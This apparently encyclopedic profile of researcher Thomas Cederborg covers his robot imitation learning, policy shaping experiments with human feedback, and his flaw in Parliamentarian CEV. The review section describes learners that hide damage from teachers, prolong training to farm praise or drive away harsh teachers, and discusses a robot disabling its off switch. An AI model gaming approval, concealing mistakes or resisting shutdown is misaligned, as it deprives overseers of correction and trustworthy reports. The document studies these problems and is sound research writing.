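# Thomas Cederborg: from robots that learn from teachers to the analysis of alignment targets

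## Career in outline and doctoral research on robots that learn from a teacher

Thomas Cederborg is an AI researcher who first worked on robots that learn by watching people and now works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He focuses on alignment targets, the goals that builders try to give a powerful, autonomous AI. He is best known for finding a flaw in Parliamentarian CEV, a proposed target under which an AI would act on the combined wishes of humanity.

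Cederborg studied physics as an undergraduate, according to his profile on the discussion site LessWrong, where he writes as ThomasCederborg. From 2009 to 2013 he was a doctoral student in Flowers, a robotics team at the French computer science institute Inria, according to an evaluation report on the team (Inria, 2017). His supervisor was Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who led Flowers. Oudeyer's page *phd students* dates the manuscript to 2013, at Université Bordeaux I, but the defence to 2014. The bibliography entry *Thomas Cederborg* also dates the thesis to 2013. In 2014 Cederborg won the Aquitaine region's prize for best PhD.

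Cederborg then joined Charles Isbell's laboratory at Georgia Tech as a postdoc, where he worked on how a machine should interpret a person's "right" and "wrong". From there he published a review article, *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (2017), the last item in the bibliography. His first LessWrong post on alignment is dated 23 August 2023. The lists of papers and posts do not show what he did in the nearly six years in between.

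### The gavagai problem for a robot

The doctoral work takes its central puzzle from the philosophy of language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist is tempted to write down "rabbit", but the scene fits "animal" or "running" just as well, and for that matter "undetached parts of a rabbit". One scene cannot tell a hearer what a new word refers to. (Cederborg has kept the joke going: his profile describes his email address as a reference to it.)

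In *From Language to Motor Gavagai*, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2013) argued that a robot faces the same problem when it learns movements by observing a teacher's demonstrations (imitation learning). For example, if a person moves a hand in a circle while a cup stands on the table and somebody else is talking, the robot has to work out what it should learn from this.

The robot first has to work out what in the scene called for the movement. It may have been the cup's position or colour, or the teacher may always draw circles, whatever the scene. The robot also needs the right frame of reference. A circle around the cup looks the same as a circle around a fixed point on the table until somebody moves the cup, and a robot that has picked the wrong frame will then draw its circle in the wrong place. Differences between the teacher's body and the learner's make this harder. Cederborg and Oudeyer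 give the example of a child copying an adult who claps. The child could match either the height of the adult's hands above the floor or the angles of the adult's arms.

The robot also may not know how many tasks it is being taught. If the teacher gives twenty demonstrations without labels, they might show twenty versions of one skill or five versions of four. Most imitation learning researchers at the time avoided this question by teaching a single task or by telling the robot which demonstrations belonged to which task. Finally, a word or hand gesture could be the instruction that the movement responds to, or it could be irrelevant, and a robot with no prior idea of language does not know that speech can carry instructions. Here motor learning and word learning become one problem, because a robot that finds out that a certain sound means it should make a certain movement has learned a word.

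Quine drew a stronger conclusion, that even all observable behaviour would leave translation undetermined. The robot's problem is easier because the robot only has to act correctly, so it doesn't need to choose between interpretations that never lead to different actions. When interpretations do lead to different actions, more demonstrations help.

### How the learner sorts out its demonstrations

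The robot learns mainly by comparing demonstrations. Demonstrations of one task resemble each other when described in the right frame of reference, but usually not in the wrong one. By searching for groups of similar movements, the robot can therefore identify the tasks and their frames together, then check what the scenes in each group had in common. *Imitation learning of motor primitives and language bootstrapping in robots* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2010) describes an architecture of this sort. It handles unlabelled demonstrations of an unknown number of tasks and includes a mechanism for detecting whether speech is relevant to a given task. Cederborg withdrew a later version of the paper in March 2012.

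Suppose, for example, that a robot has seen twenty demonstrations, and that in seven of them the teacher's hand went around a cup that stood somewhere different each time. The seven paths are scattered when plotted in the room's coordinates but nearly coincide when plotted relative to the cup, which suggests that they belong together and that the cup is the right reference point. The robot then compares the circumstances of the seven demonstrations. The cup's position and colour varied, but a second person made roughly the same sound before each movement, and that sound is rare in the other thirteen demonstrations. The sound is therefore the likely trigger, although nobody has told the robot that it is a word. In another group of demonstrations, the speech may vary freely while the cup always stands on the left, and there the robot should ignore speech and attend to the cup's position.

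To turn a set of demonstrations into movement, Cederborg used a form of Gaussian mixture regression. This method treats each recorded moment as a pair, a situation *x* and a movement *y*, and describes the whole collection of pairs as the output of several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Given a new situation, every cloud makes its own prediction, and the robot takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_k h_k(x)\left[\mu_k^{y}+\Sigma_k^{yx}\left(\Sigma_k^{xx}\right)^{-1}(x-\mu_k^{x})\right]$$

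Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cloud *k*, the $\Sigma_k$ terms describe its spread and how *y* varies with *x* inside it, and the weight $h_k(x)$ is the probability that a point at *x* came from that cloud. Placing the clouds requires knowing which points belong to which cloud, and vice versa. The standard method, expectation maximisation, therefore starts from a guess at both and improves each in turn using the other.

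The version in Cederborg's thesis, *A Formal Approach to Social Learning* (2013), is local and incremental. When the robot has to act, it collects the stored points closest to its current situation, fits a small, fixed number of clouds to them, and moves accordingly. It then collects new points based on where it has ended up. Because the robot never fits a single model to everything the teacher has shown, it can use a new demonstration as soon as it is stored.

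In the thesis's first imitation experiment, a demonstrator tried to teach a robot to choose its task based on the position of an object. The object appeared at a random spot inside one of four rectangles, and each rectangle called for a different task, such as moving the hand to the object and then drawing a circle around it. Each task was defined in one of three available coordinate systems. The demonstrations were unlabelled and the robot did not know how many tasks there were, but it could still learn them. The layout helped. The rectangles were well apart, so the stored points nearest to any new object position would nearly always belong to the correct task, and a local method would hardly need to work out the number of tasks. Learning would have been much harder if the rectangles had overlapped.

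Three further experiments added a second person, whom Cederborg calls the interactant. This person might say something or make a hand sign, and the demonstrator responded with a movement. Two of the experiments mixed linguistic tasks with others in which only the object's position mattered. The robot received no symbols identifying the word or sign. It had to infer how many words there were, how often language was present, and which demonstrations corresponded to which word. The third experiment introduced a simple grammar based on word order, and the robot imitated the demonstrator's internal cognitive operations as well as visible movements.

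Cederborg uses these results to make an argument about the origin of language. One general imitation mechanism handled both linguistic and non-linguistic tasks, so people may not need a separate faculty for acquiring language. He adds that being good at learning a language is an advantage only where a language already exists, so that advantage cannot explain how the first linguistic community arose. Being good at imitation is useful even without language, and combined with certain other abilities, such as inferring what others intend, it could have produced language. A general tendency to adopt normative rules is also central to his account. The experiments give this argument modest support, because they show that a single mechanism can be enough to learn a small set of words and a simple grammar, but not whether it would be enough for a natural language or whether children learn that way.

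As robotics, this work is now out of date. Cederborg says in his profile that his papers have no connection to deep learning, while today's robots that follow spoken or written instructions generally run large neural networks trained on text, images and many demonstrations.

### A formalism for working out what a teacher wants

The more lasting part of the thesis is theoretical. If a robot can treat a word and an object's position in the same way, it might be able to treat everything a teacher does that way. Cederborg and Oudeyer set out the theory in a 2014 journal article, *A social learning formalism*. They group demonstrations, glances, facial expressions, spoken comments, presses of a reward button and brain recordings together as "information sources". Each is partial and ambiguous evidence about what the teacher wants, and the learner must interpret all of them at once.

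They build up the theory in seven steps, from a toy world to a real one. In the toy world, the learner has a history *h* of past interactions, each consisting of a situation Ξ (the state of the world plus what the learner did) and the teacher's response, a signal *f*. From this history the learner must produce a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state of the world. The teacher's utility function, *u\**, gives a number to each combination of state and action and represents exactly what the teacher would want if fully informed, future consequences included. A second function, Ω, describes how the teacher communicates by giving the probability of each signal for a given situation, history and utility function. The learner never sees *u\**, but its success is measured by how well its policy scores on *u\**, averaged over randomly drawn states.

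When Ω is known, finding out what the teacher wants is a matter of Bayes' rule. If hypothesis $u_i$ about the teacher's wishes had probability $p_i$ beforehand, then after the signal *f* it has

$$P(u_i\mid f)=\frac{p_i\;p(f\mid h,\Xi,u_i)}{\sum_j p_j\;p(f\mid h,\Xi,u_j)}$$

A hypothesis becomes more probable when it predicted the signal better than its rivals did. Cederborg and Oudeyer often use basketball as an illustration, and the numbers in this version are made up. A robot's throw misses the hoop, but by less than the last one, and the teacher says "good robot". The robot starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the teacher wants the ball as close to the hoop as possible and that only a ball through the hoop counts. Suppose the teacher is known to comment on the quality of the throw itself, and would praise this one with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in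 the second. The probability that closeness counts then rises from 50% to 89%.

In the second step, the robot no longer knows Ω. Perhaps this teacher praises any improvement, in which case praise was 80% likely whatever the ultimate goal. If the robot gives the two habits of praising even odds as well, the same comment raises the closeness hypothesis only to 64%, and it also raises the hypothesis that the teacher praises improvement to 64%. The robot has learned about both the goal and the teacher's way of talking from a single remark, and learning more about either will later improve its estimate of the other. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that this is the same chicken-and-egg procedure as in the mixture model, with goals and habits in place of points and clouds.

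The third step lets the learner choose actions to get informative reactions. It might repeat a throw exactly to find out whether the teacher rates performance or progress, since only a teacher who rates performance should give the same verdict twice. In the fourth step, the teacher no longer sees everything. A robot unsure whether it may sweep dust under the rug should therefore do so while the teacher is looking, because the teacher's reaction is informative only if the teacher saw what the robot did. The fifth step limits what the learner can see, and the sixth removes its knowledge of how common each type of teacher is.

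The seventh step also removes the utility function, since a real person has no table of numbers in their head and the learner could not see *u\** anyway. The teacher's informed preferences replace it. Roughly, these are the actions the teacher would pick for the learner with full knowledge and understanding of every fact that the teacher counts as relevant. In Cederborg's standard example, a robot cleans an apartment to its owner's full satisfaction but makes so much noise that it disturbs the neighbours. The owner would not be happy if they knew this, so by this definition the robot chose badly. The thesis adds that the informed teacher judges what would be best for the uninformed one.

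The assumptions about the teacher start very strong and end fairly weak. At first the teacher sees the world perfectly and knows exactly what to want. By the end the teacher may be mistaken, may fail at the task being demonstrated, or may press the reward button to cheer up a robot that looks sad. The learner still has to assume something, such as that demonstrated actions are good more often than random ones. It can then learn a simple task, notice which comments and facial expressions tend to accompany success, and use those to learn harder tasks. One experiment in the thesis tested a small version of this, with a learner that estimated the task and the meaning of the teacher's evaluative comments at the same time.

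In his 2017 review, Cederborg gives the example of a teacher who eats candy in front of the television. The teacher may not want the learner to do the same, and certainly does not want it to find a more efficient way to damage teeth. The behaviour is also not a clumsy attempt at some goal that the learner could infer by averaging out the errors. A learner that treats all behaviour as an example to follow is therefore mistaken about what kind of evidence it has.

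All seven steps also assume that there is a fact about what the informed teacher would think. Cederborg and Oudeyer do not offer a way to measure it. They say that in the final setup an experimenter would have no number for how well a learner has done, so the theory defines success without supplying a test for it. The theory also does not make the learning feasible. Even in the third step, computing how useful a single action would be as a source of information takes a triple integral that they call completely intractable, and the article's algorithms illustrate how such calculations might be approximated. Cederborg and Oudeyer fairly describe the theory as the definition of a problem.

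The definition distinguishes a learner that maximises the teacher's approval from one that seeks the teacher's informed preferences. The two are easily confused, and they behave alike as long as doing what the teacher wants is the best way to get approval. They behave differently when the robot may have broken something out of the teacher's sight. The approval maximiser does better by hiding any damage, while the other learner has a reason to call the teacher over, since the teacher's reaction will help it find out whether it made a mistake.

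## Learning from human feedback at Georgia Tech

At Georgia Tech, Cederborg turned from demonstrations to a seemingly simpler kind of evidence. A person watches a program act and presses one button for "right" and another for "wrong". The program uses reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on how well things turn out, and learns over many attempts which actions bring the most reward in the long run.

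The easiest way to add a human teacher is to count "right" as a reward of +1 and "wrong" as −1. But the program adds up the rewards, so it can gain by making a mistake and correcting it. Suppose a robot steps off a path and hears "wrong", then takes three steps to get back and hears "right" each time. It is now where it started with a total reward of +2, so it should leave the path again. To prevent this, the teacher would have to make the penalty for the bad step larger than all the praise for correcting it. But in an experiment that Cederborg discusses in his 2017 review, when an agent moved to a bad spot and then worked its way back to the start, people tended to give it more positive than negative feedback over the whole loop.

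But "wrong" could also mean that the teacher thinks the action was bad in this situation, so there is nothing to add up. The robot learns that it shouldn't leave the path, and also that those three steps are a good way back if it does. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues built an algorithm on this reading in *Policy Shaping* (2013). The name refers to the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, which the feedback changes directly. Cederborg did not help invent the algorithm, but two of its inventors, Charles Isbell and Andrea Thomaz, later tested it with him.

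### The policy shaping rule

The algorithm needs one number about the teacher, the probability *C* that a label is correct. For each action in each situation, it also counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones, which gives *d*. If the action was as likely to be good as bad before anybody commented, the probability that it is good is now

$$P(\text{good})=\frac{C^{d}}{C^{d}+(1-C)^{d}}$$

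If the teacher is right 80% of the time and has given two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" give the same result as two "right" labels, because opposite labels cancel. If *C* is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the result is 0.5 whatever the labels. The rule assumes that mistakes are independent, which is only roughly true of people, since someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again.

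The program also learns from its own experience, so it multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose that, based on its own experience, the program would go left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. The teacher has labelled going right as correct two more times than as wrong, and has never commented on going left. The products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.38 for right, so the program now goes right 56% of the time. If its experience had favoured left by 90% to 10%, it would still go left 83% of the time after the same feedback. Feedback therefore matters most early on, before the program has developed strong preferences from experience.

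Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, comparing it with three methods that first converted the labels into rewards. Policy shaping did best in six of eight comparisons. The rewards sometimes produced the kind of loop described above, with Pac-Man moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came near. The other methods also had settings that depended on the size of the game. When the researchers enlarged Frogger without changing the settings, those methods barely helped, while policy shaping still sped up learning. However, the teacher in all these tests was simulated, and the researchers chose its error rate.

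### The experiment with human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulation with 26 volunteers from the campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised giving feedback on one video, and then judged two five-minute videos of games, each on a different board. Pac-Man paused after every move so the volunteer could press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. The experimenters had played the recorded games, and every volunteer judged the same moves, so any difference in the results had to come from the feedback.

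For comparison, the researchers built an oracle, a simulated teacher that used one policy that always won. It gave positive feedback when a move matched this policy, negative feedback when it didn't, and no feedback when the move had not come up in the oracle's own training. The researchers expected people's feedback to be useful, but less useful than the oracle's.

A learning program then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, and *C* was fixed at 0.7. The program gained 500 points for winning a game and lost 500 for being killed, with small adjustments for food and time. Since it eventually mastered both boards even without a teacher, the researchers measured its average score over the 1,000 games, which is higher the faster it learns.

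| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as bad | 459 | 410 |

The oracle improved the score by 18 points on each board. People with no instructions about silence improved it by 36 and 59.

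The researchers found that the oracle had labelled some good moves as bad because its own policy would have chosen different ones. Its labels were reliable where only one move would escape the ghost. A person can see that either way around a wall will work, and so doesn't discourage the program from taking either. Cederborg and colleagues say in their abstract that this "might be" why people did better, although their conclusion states it as fact. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it using an oracle that labelled every winning move as good. The 2013 experiments could not have revealed the problem, because wherever several actions tied for best, Griffith and colleagues had taken ten points off all but one of them.

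So the volunteers beat an oracle that judged rather narrowly, which is less impressive than beating a perfect teacher. The game was also tiny, and the volunteers judged recordings instead of a program that was learning from them. The published margins of error are small, at most about seven points either way, but for the human data they treat 30 learning runs with one person's labels as 30 separate samples, so they are a poor guide to how much the results would differ with another 26 people. Most importantly, nobody tried using the volunteers' labels as rewards. The experiment shows that policy shaping works with real people's feedback in this game, but not how much better it is than using that feedback as rewards.

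### What silence means

The volunteers said nothing about roughly 30% of the moves. A program can ignore this silence or treat it as a label. Cederborg and colleagues wanted to know whether silence has a natural meaning and whether instructions can change that meaning.

After the first two videos, they told the volunteers that the study was really about silence. Half learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, so they should press "c" only when sure that a move was the best one. The other half learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, so they should save "b" for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that the volunteers would not recognise them.

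Telling people that silence would count as good made their feedback much less useful, only about as useful as the oracle's. The opposite instruction, that silence would count as bad, made little difference. One likely reason for the drop is that the first group stayed silent about moves that were only fairly good, so a program that ignored silence received no feedback on those moves.

The researchers also kept the labels fixed and changed only how the program interpreted silence. With the labels from people who had no instructions about silence, counting it as "right" improved learning, especially on board 3. Counting silence as "right" even worked better than counting it as "wrong" when the teachers had been told that silence would mean "wrong". People may naturally go quiet when they are satisfied, and an instruction may not override that habit.

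But the result may have another explanation, which Cederborg and colleagues partly accept: the moves in the videos came from people who could play. A program moving at random nearly always dies, so approving of any move in the videos steers it towards sensible play, whatever the volunteers meant by their silence. When the researchers labelled every move "good", with no teacher at all, the program did significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad". Separating the two explanations would require videos of bad play. The researchers proposed testing other kinds of task and having the program learn what each teacher means by silence.

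### Later uses of policy shaping

The experiment became the standard reference for the claim that policy shaping works with people. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, says it validated with human trainers the method's model of inconsistent feedback. This slightly overstates the result, because the researchers set *C* to 0.7 and never measured how often their volunteers were right.

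Policy shaping is still in use. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) credit Griffith and colleagues for the method and apply it to agents that have already learned to score points in text adventure games. Classifiers trained on human annotations take the teacher's place. They estimate whether an available action involves, for example, killing or deception, and the agent then acts on a weighted average of its original policy and one based on these estimates. With equal weights, ethical violations fell from 162 to 100 on a scale where random play scores 100, but the agents earned only about half as many points.

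Developers of language models mostly use human feedback as a reward. They train a "reward model" to predict what people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward signal (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

### The review article: norms, wrong models and off switches

Cederborg's review, *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, connects the feedback work to his thesis, and he still recommends it as background to his posts on alignment. In it he argues that every program that learns from a person contains an interpretation of that person, whether or not its designer has thought about it. "Maximise positive minus negative feedback" is a short interpretation that sounds reasonable but is wrong, and "maximise smiles minus frowns" may be no better.

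He suggests that designers work out what they want by imagining that the learner cheats. People tend to stop giving feedback when a learner seems to have finished, so a learner could drag out its training to collect more praise. With a harsh teacher, it could make itself so unpleasant that the teacher leaves. If a designer would count these tricks as successes, they want a reward maximiser. Otherwise, they have misinterpreted the feedback by treating it as reward. A learner that treats feedback as evidence about actions has no reason to drive away a harsh teacher, who supplies plenty of information about what not to do.

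The "normative conventions" of the title are rules about what one should do, including the rules of a language. Cederborg distinguishes adopting such rules from using other people to get something. A chimpanzee looking for food will follow a human's pointing finger to one of three places, but won't conclude that the food is more likely to be there, because it doesn't assume the human is trying to help. It does draw that conclusion if the human seems to want the food and fails to reach it. The chimpanzee understands goals, but doesn't treat the search as a joint project.

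Cederborg turns to *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, for an account of how humans came to be different. Tomasello's own summary of the book, *Precís of a natural history of human morality* (2018), describes morality as a special form of cooperation that grew out of people's dependence on each other. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in his review, takes the book's central idea to be that the obligations of teamwork were the first obligations of any kind. Two people who hunt together share a goal, and later come to owe it to each other to keep going. Then tribes grew too large for everyone to know everyone. Members who followed the same customs could recognise each other and coordinate, while anybody who refused risked being taken for an outsider, so it became an advantage to do things simply because the tribe did them that way.

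Cederborg wants a learner to have this last disposition, taking up a teacher's rules without first needing to see what it gains from them. He leaves out the guilt and punishment that keep human partners in line because, he argues, such a learner has no goals that compete with the teacher's. The learners in his review lack competing goals by definition, but a designer would still have to build a learner like that.

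Even a willing learner has to work out which rule it is being taught. A "no" can mean either that an action doesn't work or that it is wrong in itself, and the learner can use how much the teacher knows to help tell which. If a parent knows that a theft was profitable and risk-free but still objects, the child can infer that the parent objects to stealing itself.

Any model of a teacher will leave out something the teacher cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how such gaps affect a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. When the person sometimes gives bad orders, this robot can do better than one that always obeys. But if its model lacks something that matters to the person, the robot mistakes sensible orders for irrational ones and disobeys too often. Milli and colleagues propose detecting this problem from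 the robot's response to the person's first order. With a suitable method of estimation, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always follow that order, so a robot that would refuse it probably has an inadequate model and should become more obedient.

Cederborg points out that the robot may also have misunderstood the order, which is a reason to obey less. If the robot knows only that there has been a misunderstanding, the two possible causes call for opposite responses. He suggests that teacher and learner try to find the source of the problem together, as people do when a conversation goes wrong.

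An attempt to switch the robot off is the same sort of evidence. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and stops the action only if it is harmful, proposing it is worth 6 on average. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants therefore gives it a reason not to disable its off switch.

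Cederborg extends the idea from the off switch to any attempt to stop or restrain a learner. The teacher may have seen a side effect the learner missed, or may not have noticed the problem the learner was trying to solve. Somebody who takes a tool out of a robot's hand may want the robot to stop, or may just want the tool. The robot could ask, revise its model, or proceed more carefully until the reason is clear. A robot that treats the attempt as information may still not give way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the incentive to defer weakens as the human's decisions get worse, and they would not want a self-driving car to let a toddler switch it off.

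## The flaw in Parliamentarian CEV and the argument against group-directed AI

Cederborg's early work was on machines that learn from one teacher at a time. In August 2023 he turned to the problem of an AI that would get its goal from billions of people who disagree. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, proposed it as the goal of a Sovereign AI, a powerful AI that pursues its goal without anyone directly controlling it.

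Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, introduces the idea with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. An AI following CEV would similarly work out what humanity would want if people knew everything the AI knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, and it would act where most of them agreed. Nearly everyone would presumably object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would not choose their pizza toppings.

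Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people could accept without first settling their moral disagreements. If the ancient Greeks had built an AI, they might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with the result. He thought CEV was much too difficult for a first project and that a more limited AI should be built before it.

### A parliament of delegates

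CEV needs a way to handle people who still disagree after this reflection. Arbital's entry uses a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 for a person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates bargain over what the person should do. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV), the delegates represent people instead of theories, and they decide what the AI does.

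Bargaining lets a delegate give way on most questions in exchange for influence on the few that matter most to the person they represent. The entry's example is animal rights. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them, so a small group that strongly opposed the practice should be able to prevent it.

The delegates must also negotiate as if one vote, drawn at random, would decide everything. This is the random-dictator baseline. The parliament actually counts the votes in the normal way, but if the delegates negotiated on that basis, 51% of them could ignore the other 49%. Because they negotiate as if any vote might be the one that counts, even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something.

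### The fanatics

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg showed that this protection for minorities can give a few hateful people control. He assumed that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so bad extrapolation can't cause any failure. He also had the parliament vote only once, on which successor AI to build, because a parliament that votes on many questions separately can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

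Suppose that a few people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve this, much as some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, and aren't bluffing to get a better deal. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer. They would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

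The heretics' delegates believe that a fanatic's vote might be the one drawn. For the people they represent, even a small chance of the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise may be worse than the certainty of a milder one. The delegates can remove that chance only by giving the fanatics a reason to vote differently, so they agree to vote for the milder punishment, which then wins almost unanimously even though nearly everyone hates it.

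"Lesser" is relative. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designed to make that heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years. The heretics still accept this, as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

### How much the fanatics can demand

A simple calculation shows when this works. Let *p* be the fraction of fanatics, and suppose that everyone else agrees on what the best outcome would be. The others will then accept any deal whose value *V* to them satisfies

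$$V \ge (1-p)\times \text{best} + p\times \text{worst}$$

The right-hand side is the value they expect if they refuse to deal and the parliament draws a vote at random. In the table, the best outcome is worth 1 to them, and a future that is neither good nor bad is worth 0.

| Fraction of fanatics | Value of the worst outcome | Lowest value the others accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −100 | −0.01 |
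| 1 in 100 | −1 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −100 | about 0.9999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1,000,000,000 | about −999 |

In the first row, the others would accept a future slightly worse than nothing, so the fanatics can take everything. One fanatic in a million gains almost nothing if the worst outcome has a value of −100, but can demand something horrific if that value is −1 billion. The argument therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome is compared with how good the best one is.

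The formula gives the most that the others would concede, but the fanatics might get less. If their preferences are the exact reverse of everyone else's, the only deal both sides accept is at that limit. But Cederborg's fanatics are willing to settle for less than the maximum, which leaves a range of possible deals, and the bargaining rules would determine which one is reached.

In a comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one reader called the argument a type of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dictates what a person does. The reader thought that human preferences have limits, and that near those limits the lesser and maximum punishments would be about equally bad, so the heretics would gain nothing by conceding the lesser one. Cederborg replied that one person in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not a tiny probability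 in this sense. He agreed that the heretics would not accept his lesser punishment if it was about as bad as the maximum. But he doubted that it would be, because a heretic can understand everything that happens in the lesser punishment, whereas a superintelligence would design the maximum one to horrify that particular heretic.

Limits on preferences don't remove the flaw. A worst outcome of −100 is a limit, and it still lets 1% of the population take everything. The fanatics lose most of their power only if the best and worst outcomes are of similar size, as in the second row. Another commenter expected the two to be roughly similar in a future full of minds designed for happiness, since such minds need not have a greater capacity for suffering than for joy, as evolved creatures seem to.

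PCEV rewards malice regardless of the exact numbers. Someone who wants to inflict minor harm on everyone can ask for a minor concession in return for not voting for it, and someone who wants to inflict severe harm can ask for more. Cederborg illustrates this by reversing Arbital's animal rights example. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff campaigns alongside him but actually cares about moral purity, and once he learns that well-informed people would still choose to eat meat, he wants them punished. Nobody can tell the two apart in a political debate, but PCEV would give one Jeff more power than a large number of Todds.

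### What Yudkowsky accepted

Yudkowsky added a signed note to Arbital's entry in 2023, agreeing with Cederborg about the baseline. His example, shown in the table's first row, is that if 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can "steal the entire future". He considers this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't have tried to anyway.

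This is a significant concession from CEV's originator, but it is narrower than Cederborg's claim. Yudkowsky rejects one starting point for negotiations. In the same 2023 post, Cederborg had already argued against every AI that does what a group wants, whatever rules it uses to determine what the group wants. He would therefore still object to a parliament with a different baseline, which Yudkowsky might accept.

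A reviewer for LessWrong's 2023 Review, in which users look back at posts from that year, praised the post's narrow focus on one bug and on a criterion for catching similar ones. The reviewer thought a smaller example would have been clearer, since some people had fixated on the 10<sup>15</sup> years of torture, and suggested one about cake and spanking with five people, one of them a sadist. The formula works here too. If cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −4, a one-in-five chance of the sadist getting their way makes refusing to deal worth 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the four would give up all their cake to avoid that risk. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence would have values as clean and easy to analyse as PCEV.

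### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg traces the problem to how PCEV adopts preferences about particular people. Suppose Steve is an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. Billions of others have preferences about what should happen to him, and the AI adopts some of them. Steve has one voice among billions in deciding which ones it adopts, as he does in every other decision.

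In Cederborg's modified version, MPCEV, the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule protects everyone else. A fanatic whose vote was selected could no longer order the maximum punishment, so that worst outcome would no longer enter the calculation and the heretics would not need to make concessions to avoid it.

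The filter is the outline of a solution, and Cederborg presents it as a large family of possible designs. Its wording leaves difficult cases. A zealot may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, and the designers would have to decide whether that counts as concern for his well-being. The lesser punishment in Cederborg's example is also difficult, because the AI torments newly created minds and never touches Steve. Wanting this in order to distress Steve is plausibly a preference about him, but the filter might allow the preference if someone wanted those minds to suffer for another reason.

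By January 2025, Cederborg had named what the filter provides "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence" (SPADI). An AI has SPADI if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. He considers SPADI necessary for safety but far from sufficient. He admits that the concept is vague, so he expects it to be most useful for rejecting proposals that clearly lack it.

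### Other ways of combining what people want

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argued that the problem extends well beyond PCEV. One obvious repair, replacing the random dictator with a vote, can still let some people use the AI to hurt others. The Condorcet criterion, a standard principle of voting theory, requires a voting method to choose any option that would beat every other in a one-to-one contest. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats every alternative, so an AI that follows the criterion must choose it, however little the majority cares. In ordinary politics, a majority like this would hold back because persecution could hurt them too and might start a civil war, but a superintelligence could carry it out at no risk to them. The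 random-dictator baseline was meant to restrain such a majority by making it uncertain of victory.

Another approach is to add up everyone's preferences. The AI gives each person a utility function over the options and rescales the functions so that nobody gains influence just by using bigger numbers. One method gives all the functions the same variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. Nearly all of Bob's numbers are the same, so their variance is small and the rescaling magnifies the one that differs.

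With *N* equally weighted options, the gap between Bob's favourite and everything else becomes about √*N*. For someone who finds half the options good and half bad, the gap between the good and bad options is only 2. If there are 10,000 options, Bob can outvote about 50 such people. He needs about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> options to outvote eight billion, which is not many when the options are all the successor AIs that anyone could design. Bob would then get what he wants even if everybody else considered it the worst possible outcome. His power depends on how finely the designers divide up the options, and he would lose most of it if the list were short.

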